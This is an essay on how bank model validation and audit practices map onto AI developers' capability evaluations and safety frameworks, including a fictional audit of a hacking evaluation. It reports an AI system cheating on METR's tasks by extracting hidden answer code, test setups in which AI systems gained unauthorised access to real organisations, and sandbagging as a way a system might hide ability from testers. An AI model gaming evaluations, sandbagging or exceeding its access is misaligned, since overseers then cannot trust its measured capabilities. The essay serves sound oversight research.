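Beyer and Kund had no measure of how good each bank's validators or auditors were, so their study can't show whether better checks would have reduced the add-ons. Banks with more spare capital received larger add-ons. This might be because supervisors were tougher on them or, as Beyer and Kund noted, because their models underestimated risk and so made them look better capitalised than they were.

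### Models that erred in the bank's favour

Honest modelling mistakes should overestimate risk about as often as they underestimate it. Several studies have found that underestimates were more common, particularly where they lowered the bank's capital requirement.

A bank that estimates a lower probability of default can hold much less capital. Suppose it lends $100 million to a company, with a 45 percent loss on default and a maturity of two and a half years. Under the Basel Committee's formula for corporate loans, at the basic 8 percent rate, the bank needs about $9.2 million of capital if it estimates the default probability at 2 percent, but only about $7.4 million if it estimates 1 percent.

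Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied German banks after new rules allowed them to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Banks moved their portfolios to the new system gradually, so the researchers could compare loans under the model-based rules with loans still under fixed weights. An earlier version of the study reported that the banks' estimated default probabilities were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. The banks nevertheless charged higher interest on the loans under the model-based rules. Beyer and Kund also describe this pattern, in which estimated risk fell while interest and default rates rose. It suggests that lenders understood the risk and charged for it, even though the models did not fully reflect it.

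*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares the risk estimates that different banks reported for the same borrower in US syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. If one bank puts the borrower's default probability at 1 percent and another at 2 percent, whether the borrower defaults can't settle which bank was right. But over many loans, banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than their partners did. The tendency was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves the bank more or is harder to dispute. The estimates of banks with little capital were also less closely related to the loans' interest rates.

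Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found a similar pattern in trading models in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017). When a bank's equity capital fell, it had more exceptions to its own value-at-risk estimates in the following quarter, as would happen if it had started underreporting risk. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. The researchers also tested whether capital savings explained the pattern, using the point at which Basel rules start to penalise additional exceptions, and the results supported that explanation.

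The bias was stronger where it saved more capital, and lenders charged for risk that their models underestimated. Incompetence alone doesn't readily explain either pattern, though banks short of capital might also have worse modelling teams or more volatile portfolios. The cause need not be deliberate manipulation, because a developer can produce a biased model without falsifying anything, by trying five reasonable methods and keeping the one with the lowest capital requirement.

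Independent validation exists to stop this type of error, but a model chosen this way might still pass every test that validators run. They would need to ask which other methods the developer had tried and why he had rejected them. Auditors could look for the pattern across the bank's model inventory, for example by checking whether model changes lowered the capital requirement much more often than they raised it.

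The studies do not show that most models are biased. Beyer and Kund cite more recent supervisory data in which a sizeable share of models did not underestimate risk, and they note that many banks add a margin of caution to their estimates. They also suggest being somewhat sceptical of the older studies because regulators have since replaced the rules under which the data were produced.

### Why nobody knows how many bad models the layers stopped

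The number of faulty models that supervisors find at a bank doesn't show what share of the bad models its validators caught. If supervisors find ten seriously faulty models, the validators might have stopped 90 others, a catch rate of 90 percent, or only one, a catch rate of about 9 percent. Calculating the rate would require the bank's record of models that validators rejected or forced developers to change, which banks rarely publish.

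The public record of failures is incomplete too. Beyer and Kund note that a search for published losses from faulty credit-rating models finds very few cases, while supervisory data show far more. Most model errors reduce a bank's profit without threatening its survival, so outsiders never hear of them. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error became famous because it contributed to a $6.2 billion loss. In a small portfolio, the same wrong divisor might have cost a few thousand dollars and been quietly corrected.

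Audit's contribution is even harder to isolate, and none of the studies and reviews described here separates it from validation's. Banks with good auditors probably also have good validators and competent managers, so a simple comparison between banks would count their effects as audit's. Any list of faults also omits some of the benefit, because a developer who expects a serious review may fix the model before submitting it.

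A bank could roughly estimate what share of faults its validators catch by having auditors retest some models without first seeing the validators' conclusions. Suppose the validators found 40 faults in a group of models, and auditors who retested the same models found eight of those faults and two new ones. The validators caught eight of the auditors' ten, which suggests that they catch about 80 percent of all faults and that the group contains about 50. This assumes that a fault the validators missed is as easy for the auditors to find as any other. If both teams trained on the same methods and overlook the same things, the true number of faults is higher and the validators' catch rate is lower than 80 percent.

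## Which parts of the bank arrangement exist in AI evaluation?

AI developers have most of the first layer of the bank arrangement, since their own staff design and run evaluations. They have a growing part of the second, as outside reviewers have begun to challenge the results. They have little of the third. In their published safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not make an internal audit function responsible for telling the board whether these checks work.

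### Matching an evaluation to a bank model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new AI system can break into computer networks well enough to need stronger safeguards. It collects 100 hacking tasks and decides in advance that the system reaches the capability threshold if it solves 50 of them.

The inputs are the tasks, the system's settings (such as how long it may reason before answering) and the elicitation, which includes how many attempts the system gets at each task. If the system has a 10 percent chance of solving any task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 10 of the 100 tasks with one attempt each. With ten attempts, its chance on each task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, so it will solve about 65 tasks, which moves it from far below the threshold to well above it.

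The calculation consists of running the tasks and scoring the answers. The developer may combine the resulting score with other evidence in a written judgement of risk. The developer uses this output to decide whether the system has reached the threshold and which safeguards it needs.

| Part | Loan-loss model | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Borrowers' records and an assumption about unemployment | Tasks, the AI system's settings and the elicitation |
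| Calculation | The formula for default probabilities | Running the tasks and scoring the answers |
| Output | An expected loss of $1.2 million | A score or a written risk judgement |
| Use | Setting the reserve | Deciding whether the system has reached a capability threshold |

The evaluation needs to be validated, not the AI system. The two are easy to confuse because AI developers call their systems "models". In the bank comparison, the AI system corresponds to the borrowers, because it is what the developer is trying to measure. A bank's validators check whether the formula estimates default well enough for the bank to rely on it, rather than deciding whether each borrower is creditworthy. Validators of the hacking test would likewise check whether the 100 tasks resemble real attacks, whether one attempt is enough, and whether the scoring software recognises a correct answer.

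It also matters whom a reviewer is independent of. The staff who designed the hacking test may have had no part in training the AI system, which gives them better incentives to report a dangerous result. But someone else has to validate the test, because they built it. In December 2023, for example, Google described "assurance evaluations" of its first Gemini systems, which a group outside the development team ran on test data that the developers had not seen. This separated the testers from the developers but did not by itself provide anyone to check the tests.

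AI evaluations differ most from bank models in their output. Some of the most important conclusions about AI systems, such as "the risk is low", fall outside both bank definitions of a model because they contain no number. The 2026 definition would also exclude an evaluation that only counts correct answers, although such a count can mislead a decision maker as badly as a complex formula can.

### How evaluations go wrong

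Scoring rules alone can change an evaluation's result more than twentyfold. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public system it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

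METR's standard method, which counts every cheating attempt as a failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The estimates are so far apart partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits an S-shaped curve to the system's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task of length *t* is:

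*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and the longest tasks in the test take eight hours. A system that completes 55 percent of them has a time horizon of about 11 hours. At 70 percent the figure is 33 hours, and at 90 percent it is more than 300. Once a system completes most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon is longer than any task in the test, and a few disputed answers can change it greatly. Discarding cheating attempts created a different problem by leaving METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

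METR still had to assess risk, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading systems and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but a validator would have to examine those scores too, because the time horizon could not support the conclusion.

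The software around an AI system can matter as much as the scoring. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games that a system must work out without instructions. It used two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the system and the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own systems. The standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra chooses to write, while the other preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

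The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the harness with OpenAI's features, well above its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI had already found in July that the same kinds of features made a large difference to an earlier system (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

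Both of Astra's scores are valid. The score from the standard harness is meant for comparing systems from different companies on equal terms, and the other score shows what a system can do with its developer's tools. A developer deciding whether a dangerous capability has reached a threshold would usually need the second kind of score, since customers, or someone who steals the system, may also have those tools. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but developers face the same choice of harness in tests that do.

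Astra's 99.9 percent score was also misused. Many people compared it with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW. TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed. The comparison would have been wrong even if both scores had passed validation.

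The tasks can be faulty too. SWE-bench Pro tests whether AI systems can change real software projects without breaking them, and 731 of its tasks are public. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. By July, OpenAI had examined SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation.

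An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task several times, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, concluded that 200 were broken. OpenAI also had five experienced software engineers review each flagged task, which gave a count of 249. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed among the other 445.

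Some faults make an AI system look worse than it is, such as a test that rejects a correct solution for not following unstated details. Others make it look better, such as a test that covers too little and accepts an incomplete solution. The best reported pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3 percent, or about 587 of 731. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes must have come from broken tasks. Some of these may reflect weak tests, and others lucky guesses at unstated requirements. A developer therefore can't correct the score by adding or subtracting 30 points.

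In a bank, OpenAI's detailed audit of the test would have been a late validation of a vendor's model, because OpenAI had already recommended the test. OpenAI says that evaluation results inform its safety decisions as well as its research. The audit also illustrates what validation can find, since the reviewers looked at individual tasks as well as the average score.

Evaluations can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that misconfigured tests had led the company's AI systems to gain unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

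### Who builds, challenges and decides at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detail about who does what. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its AI systems' capabilities, its safeguards and its overall judgement of the risk.

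Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. This resembles validation, but Anthropic doesn't require the internal commenters to be independent of the drafters and gives them no power to stop a deployment. The 2011 guidance expected a bank's validators to be able to do more than comment.

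The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports that staff may have broken it. Combining these jobs means that someone with real influence understands the evaluations, but the officer would have to question her own decisions to find out whether the process had failed.

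After approving a report, the two executives send it, with their decisions and the internal comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of Anthropic's directors. The board therefore normally hears about a decision from the people who made it, after they have made it. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' systems already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

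The directors get more than the executives' summary. The internal comments could show them where staff disagreed, and the policy also provides for quarterly updates on reports of possible violations. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report concerns anonymously. Concerns about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. These channels are valuable, but they depend on an employee noticing a problem and reporting it, whereas an auditor looks for problems whether or not anyone has complained.

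Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when both an AI system has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the capability condition a "very high bar". In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review at other times and to approve the reviewers.

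The requirements for these reviewers are close to the banking concept of effective challenge. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic and have reasons to be candid. They receive an almost complete report and publish their assessment of its reasoning, including any disagreement and whether the redactions were reasonable. They can't block a deployment, so their influence depends on whether executives, directors or the public listen.

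The closest thing to an audit in the policy is a separate review, roughly once a year, in which a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Anthropic says this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An audit of that depth checks existence and timeliness. A reviewer could confirm that the Risk Report appeared on time and reached the board without discovering that a hacking test had allowed only one attempt per task. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but doesn't say who must carry them out or how independent they must be. The policy doesn't require the results of either review to go to the board.

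Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude, the company's own AI system, critiques the risk assessment. Claude may well spot a gap in the argument, but it can't count as an independent reviewer because the assessment concerns the risks of Claude systems.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI assigns these roles in its Preparedness Framework. The second version dates from April 2025, and METR was still using it as its reference in June 2026. Under that version, OpenAI's staff evaluate each new system in a small number of risk areas and summarise the results in a capabilities report. They use automated tests and slower, more detailed studies that can confirm or contradict the tests' results.

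OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the report, judges whether the system has reached a threshold and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine decisions and ask for information, and the board can reverse a decision.

The advisory group is a clearer second line than the commenters at Anthropic, because it has a defined job and reports its conclusions directly to the decision maker. But it also oversees the framework as a whole, and the framework doesn't provide for an internal auditor who would tell the board if the group regularly accepted weak evidence.

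In the trial version of the framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluation results, either by reproducing them or by reviewing the methods. Reproducing a result, which auditors call reperformance, goes much further than Anthropic's procedural review. The 2025 version instead provides for outside testing of a system when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. Both options can improve a particular decision, but OpenAI chooses when to use them.

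Google DeepMind gives less detail in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised twice in 2025. Its staff run "early warning evaluations", with an alert level low enough to warn them before a system reaches a dangerous capability. In the February version, the company named three internal councils that could approve its response to an alert. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, was also to periodically review how the company carried out the framework.

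In September 2025 Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before releasing a system that had reached one of its critical capability levels. It said it would do the same before some large internal deployments. A council that reviews a safety case can challenge the evaluations behind it, as a bank's validators would. The periodic review of the framework looks more like an audit, but a council that also approves individual decisions has a stake in finding that the process works. The 2011 bank guidance ruled out the same conflict for auditors.

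### What METR's outside reviews add

METR has tested AI systems with its own tasks and has also reviewed developers' assessments. These are different services, although people often call both "independent evaluation."

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was the first kind. OpenAI gave METR access to the system, including a version without the usual safeguards and a record of the system's unedited reasoning. METR then produced its own estimate instead of checking how OpenAI had arrived at one. Banks call this benchmarking, and METR's estimate needs validating too. METR did part of that validation itself by publishing all three time horizons and explaining why it trusted none of them.

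OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. The two organisations informally agreed that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR disclosed that it had worked under similar terms when it assessed an earlier OpenAI system, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

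METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report are much closer to validation, because they test the developer's evidence and reasoning. The reviews differ greatly in depth. For the part about AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes, the reviewers read only Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Reviewers who read only a report can find gaps in its argument but would miss any scoring error it doesn't reveal.

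Another team, METR, went further in examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. One of the company's thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration", which broadly means that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the research. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached this threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining that claim, with access to internal test scores and interviews with researchers, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the findings.

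METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the systems Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that those systems had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. For October, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range extends well below and above two, the estimate alone can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who nevertheless thought that it had, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

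The review also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. The public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed" it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. "Less than two" summarized that figure accurately, but readers could not tell from it how close the decision was. The board had access to the fuller version, so the difference mattered mainly to outsiders.

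Those outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. His reason is serious. Banks' validation reports are also confidential, but a bank's auditors and examiners can read them.

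Anthropic may have later changed its position. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article from 19 November, relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If METR's findings led to the activation, they would be an example of effective challenge, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. McCandlish had said two weeks earlier that Anthropic was preparing its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

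### Which checks are validation and which are audit

Most of the existing checks belong in the second line.

| Check | What the reviewers examine | Nearest bank equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal comments on Anthropic's Risk Reports | Methods, evidence and gaps | Validation, but with no stated independence |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Capability results and safeguards | Validation, plus advice on approval |
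| Google DeepMind's councils | Responses to alerts | Approval, with some validation |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The AI system, using METR's own tasks | Benchmarking, one part of validation |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report | The developer's evidence and reasoning | Validation |
| Anthropic's yearly outside review | Whether the company followed its main procedures | Audit, at a shallow depth |

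METR's 11-week assessment was far more thorough than many audits, but it was validation, because it examined whether Anthropic was right about the speed of its research. An auditor would examine whether Anthropic has a dependable way of finding out when its evaluations are wrong, including those that no outsider has reviewed. For instance, they would check whether every evaluation behind a threshold decision had an independent reviewer, and what happened when that reviewer objected. Outside proposals for giving AI developers an internal audit function would make this work someone's responsibility.

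Anthropic's yearly review covers the whole process, as an audit should, but not the quality of the work. METR examines quality closely, but only in the areas it agrees to review. A developer could therefore pass both checks while relying on a faulty biology test, if staff followed every step of the procedure when approving it and METR never saw it.

Anthropic has also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to the company. McCandlish said that this arrangement is separate from METR's assessment. Continuing access would let the embedded evaluators check late changes, which several reviewers of the Federal Reserve's stress-test models could not do. They will act as validators if they test individual results, and as auditors if they judge how the company handles all of its results.

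### What law and voluntary commitments require

The European Union comes closest to asking AI developers for a third line. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems to evaluate those systems. Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

Signatories commit to scientifically rigorous, reproducible evaluations, with elicitation strong enough to show what a system can do. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched properly and found none. These commitments cover the first and second lines.

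The code's provisions on responsibility inside the company go further. A signatory is to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, about the company's risk assessment and safeguards. An internal audit function "or equivalent" is to support that person. This is essentially the bank auditor's role, and the three companies have promised it even though their own frameworks don't describe such a function. They may have assigned the job internally without publicising it. The code doesn't specify how deeply the auditors must look, so a signatory could satisfy the wording by having them check only dates and signatures.

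US requirements focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new system, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could comply by stating that none were.

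The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers a broader subject but is weaker, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories, who include the heads of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor who reports to a board committee would supply much of what the companies' frameworks lack. But an auditor could fulfil a promise to examine "internal controls" by confirming that an evaluation policy exists, without examining any evaluations.

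## What would an audit of AI evaluations on the bank pattern examine?

Researchers have published at least three proposals for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. All three cover evaluations, but they give auditors different jobs.

### Three proposals

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, starts from the board's need for information. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Where a company has both roles, the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. Schuett concluded from public information that the leading AI developers did not seem to have an internal audit function.

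Evaluations are his first example of what such a function could examine. He gives four reasons they may mislead and pairs each with a task for auditors. The last column of this table adds who would normally do that work in a bank.

| Why an evaluation may mislead | What Schuett would have auditors do | Who would do it in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never tested for the capability | Examine how the developer chooses its evaluations, and learn what other developers test | Auditors |
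| Laboratory results may not carry over to real use | Try to predict later evaluation results from earlier ones | Validators |
| The people who build the system also test it | Oversee discussions of the results and challenge biased readings | Validators |
| A system might deceive its testers | Test the system for deceptive abilities, if they have the skill | Validators |

Most of this is validation, and the 2011 bank guidance would have barred auditors who did validation from assessing the overall framework. Schuett comes closer to bank audit when he suggests attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework in substance or only as a formality. He draws on the Three Lines Model, which he notes is particularly popular in finance, and on a framework for coordinating assurance from different sources. Both concern corporate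 governance in general, not the auditing of models.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample work plan that begins with a 100-day audit of the evaluation of dangerous cyber capabilities. The hypothetical bank's auditors could read 99 validation files in about twice that time. The AI company's auditors would study the evaluation method, the completed tests and the performance data, and interview the evaluators. Gomez and colleagues propose that the company keep its own head of audit, who could bring in outside specialists.

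Two of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest apply directly to evaluations. In one, auditors confirm that the company released the same version that passed the safety tests. In the other, they confirm that the evaluators used rigorous elicitation and that the results accurately reflect what the system can do. An auditor can check the elicitation from the test logs, but to confirm that the results are accurate, she would need to estimate the system's ability herself, which is itself an evaluation. Gomez and colleagues cite the Basel Committee's general principles on corporate governance for banks, including its concerns about auditors' independence, but do not use any bank guidance on model risk.

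Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits by outside organisations and consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. They define four AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, run their own tests and interview key staff. At the next level, they spend months, see far more internal records and reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. They do not think the two highest levels are feasible yet.

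These levels combine work that banks keep separate. Running new tests on a system is benchmarking, which belongs to validation. Auditors can reproduce a sample of the company's tests, which is called reperformance. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from six fields: food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing (hiring experts to attack a computer system) and financial auditing. They do not include bank model risk management, although that is where auditors have the most experience judging other people's checks on estimates.

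### An illustrative audit

The following example, including its figures, is fictional. A developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once an AI system can solve at least 10 percent of hard hacking tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The evaluation team ran 20 of these tasks and the system solved none, so the company judged it to be below the threshold and released it. Six weeks later, an internal auditor begins reviewing the evaluation.

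As in a bank audit, the auditor sets her criteria before testing anything. The developer's written standard for evaluations requires ten attempts at each task, a fixed set of hacking tools and an independent review before release. Any exception needs written approval from the head of safety before the test begins.

She then checks the inventory of required evaluations against computing and deployment logs. The logs show three versions of the system in use: the public one, one with fewer filters for a government customer, and an internal one that has longer to reason and can run code on the company's machines. The inventory contains cyber evaluations for only the first two. Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of gap, where an auditor can find that a company controls its flagship product well but miss a riskier version elsewhere.

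Next, the auditor asks whether the team tested what the company released. She compares hashes of the two sets of weights, the numbers a system learns in training that determine how it behaves, and finds that they match. The settings differ, however, because only the released version can search the web. The standard calls for a new test after any "material" change, but nobody recorded a decision on whether web search was material. Brundage and colleagues note that the field has not agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a fresh assessment. The auditor can therefore report that nobody applied the rule, but not that the team broke it.

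According to the logs, the team made one attempt at each task instead of the ten required by the elicitation standard. Suppose the system has a 3 percent chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, it would score zero in 54 percent of evaluations (0.97^20). With ten attempts at each, it would score zero in about 0.2 percent (0.97^200) and solve 26 percent of the tasks on average, well above the threshold.

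The auditor looks for an approved exception and finds only a chat message in which the team's leader wrote that one attempt would be enough because computing time was short. The leader had no authority to decide that. The auditor also counts the exceptions from the past year. If nine of the last 12 evaluations departed from the standard, with or without approval, the written standard no longer describes how the company tests its systems.

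She then reads how the team classified the 20 runs that failed. In 14, the system worked until it gave up or ran out of time. In four, the simulated network crashed. In the other two, the system refused because its safety training had taught it to decline such requests. The team had scored all 20 as failures to solve the task.

Crashes are a common hazard. Brundage and colleagues list software faults that appear only after hours of testing, very large systems that respond too slowly for the testing software, and providers that switch to a weaker version under heavy load without telling the testers. Their examples come from outside evaluators, but a company's own staff can have similar problems. A crashed run gives little evidence of whether the system could have finished the task. A refusal is evidence of unwillingness, and the system may not refuse someone who gets around its safety training,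 or who steals the weights and retrains it. The team should have repeated the four crashed runs and retried the two refused tasks on a version trained not to refuse.

A researcher from another team reviewed the evaluation before release. He had no part in designing the tasks, so the review was formally independent. In his memo he called the method appropriate and the result clear. When the auditor interviews him, he says he had one afternoon for the review and saw the scores but not the logs. He mentioned neither limitation in the memo.

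Finally, she traces how the result was reported to the people who relied on it. The evaluation team reported zero out of 20 with one attempt at each task. The summary for the chief executive left out the number of attempts and said that the system "cannot carry out advanced cyberattacks". According to the minutes, a director asked whether the result had been close to the 10 percent threshold. An executive answered that it could not have been further away, and no one in the room had been given a reason to doubt this.

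### What zero out of 20 can establish

The auditor would expect the reviewer to have asked how high the system's true success rate could be, given a score of zero. Assume at first that the team had followed the standard and that all 20 runs were valid. The formula for a clean sample of validation files, solved for the true success rate *p* instead of the sample size, gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

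*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A score of zero is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold, so even a perfect run of this test could not have supported the company's conclusion with 95 percent confidence. A system that solves exactly 10 percent of such tasks would score zero about 12 percent of the time. The team would have needed 29 tasks without a success to rule out a rate of 10 percent.

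The actual test was weaker because it had only 14 valid runs, which raises the upper limit to about 19 percent. That figure also applies only to a single attempt. The standard allows ten, and a system that usually fails on the first attempt may succeed on a later one.

The 14 percent limit also assumes that the 20 results are independent. Suppose the tasks are split evenly across four simulated networks, and a system that cannot get into a network fails all five tasks there. The team then has four independent results instead of 20, and the upper limit rises to about 53 percent. In the worst case, all 20 failures have the same cause, such as a missing software tool or sandbagging, where the system recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. The team then has the equivalent of one result, and the upper limit is 95 percent.

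A reviewer can look for some shared causes by checking whether the system solved easier tasks in the same set-up. If it did, the tools were probably working. But the system could still be sandbagging by solving the easy tasks and holding back on the hard ones.

The other condition is that the tasks represent the attacks the company is worried about. A bank's auditor can draw validation files at random from the inventory, but nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks to draw 20 from. Evaluators write or collect tasks, and they may prefer those that a computer can score. The tasks are what the IIA calls proxy data, a closely correlated substitute for something the developer cannot observe. The reviewer should ask what evidence supports the correlation.

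Suppose 70 percent of the attacks that matter are somewhat easier than the 20 test tasks, and the system would succeed in 40 percent of the easier attacks and none of the rest. Its overall success rate would be 28 percent, although it scored zero on the test. An unrepresentative test can also make a system look too dangerous. For example, if no one defends the simulated networks, the tasks may be easier than attacking a company whose security staff are watching.

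The reviewer didn't need advanced statistics to raise any of this. He could have written that zero successes in 14 valid runs, with one attempt each, did not show that the system was below the threshold. The chief executive might still have released it based on other evidence, but she would have known that this test was inconclusive.

### From finding the memo to rerunning the tasks

The levels of audit depth described earlier give very different results on this file.

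| Depth | What the auditor does | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Finds the review memo | Someone signed it |
| Timeliness and completeness | Compares the memo with the written standard | It predates the release but omits the missing attempts |
| Judgement of the tests | Reads the memo alongside the logs and interviews the reviewer | He never asked whether the test was large enough |
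| Reperformance | Rescores existing transcripts or reruns a few tasks | Whether the recorded results are right |
| Rival evaluation | Writes new tasks and tests the system on them | A second estimate of what the system can do |

The auditor can show that the company's conclusion lacked support just by judging the review, using the logs, an interview and simple arithmetic. If she read only the memo, she would pass the file.

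Rescoring takes more skill but still uses the company's own evidence. Suppose a cybersecurity specialist on the audit team rescores the 14 valid transcripts, which record everything the system did during each run, without seeing the original scores. In one, the system stole the secret file it was supposed to steal, but the scoring program rejected the answer because of an extra line of text. The system had therefore solved one task in 14, and the upper limit on its success rate is about 30 percent. The reported result was wrong as well as uncertain. The auditor would show the transcript to the evaluation team before reporting the error, in case her specialist has misread the task.

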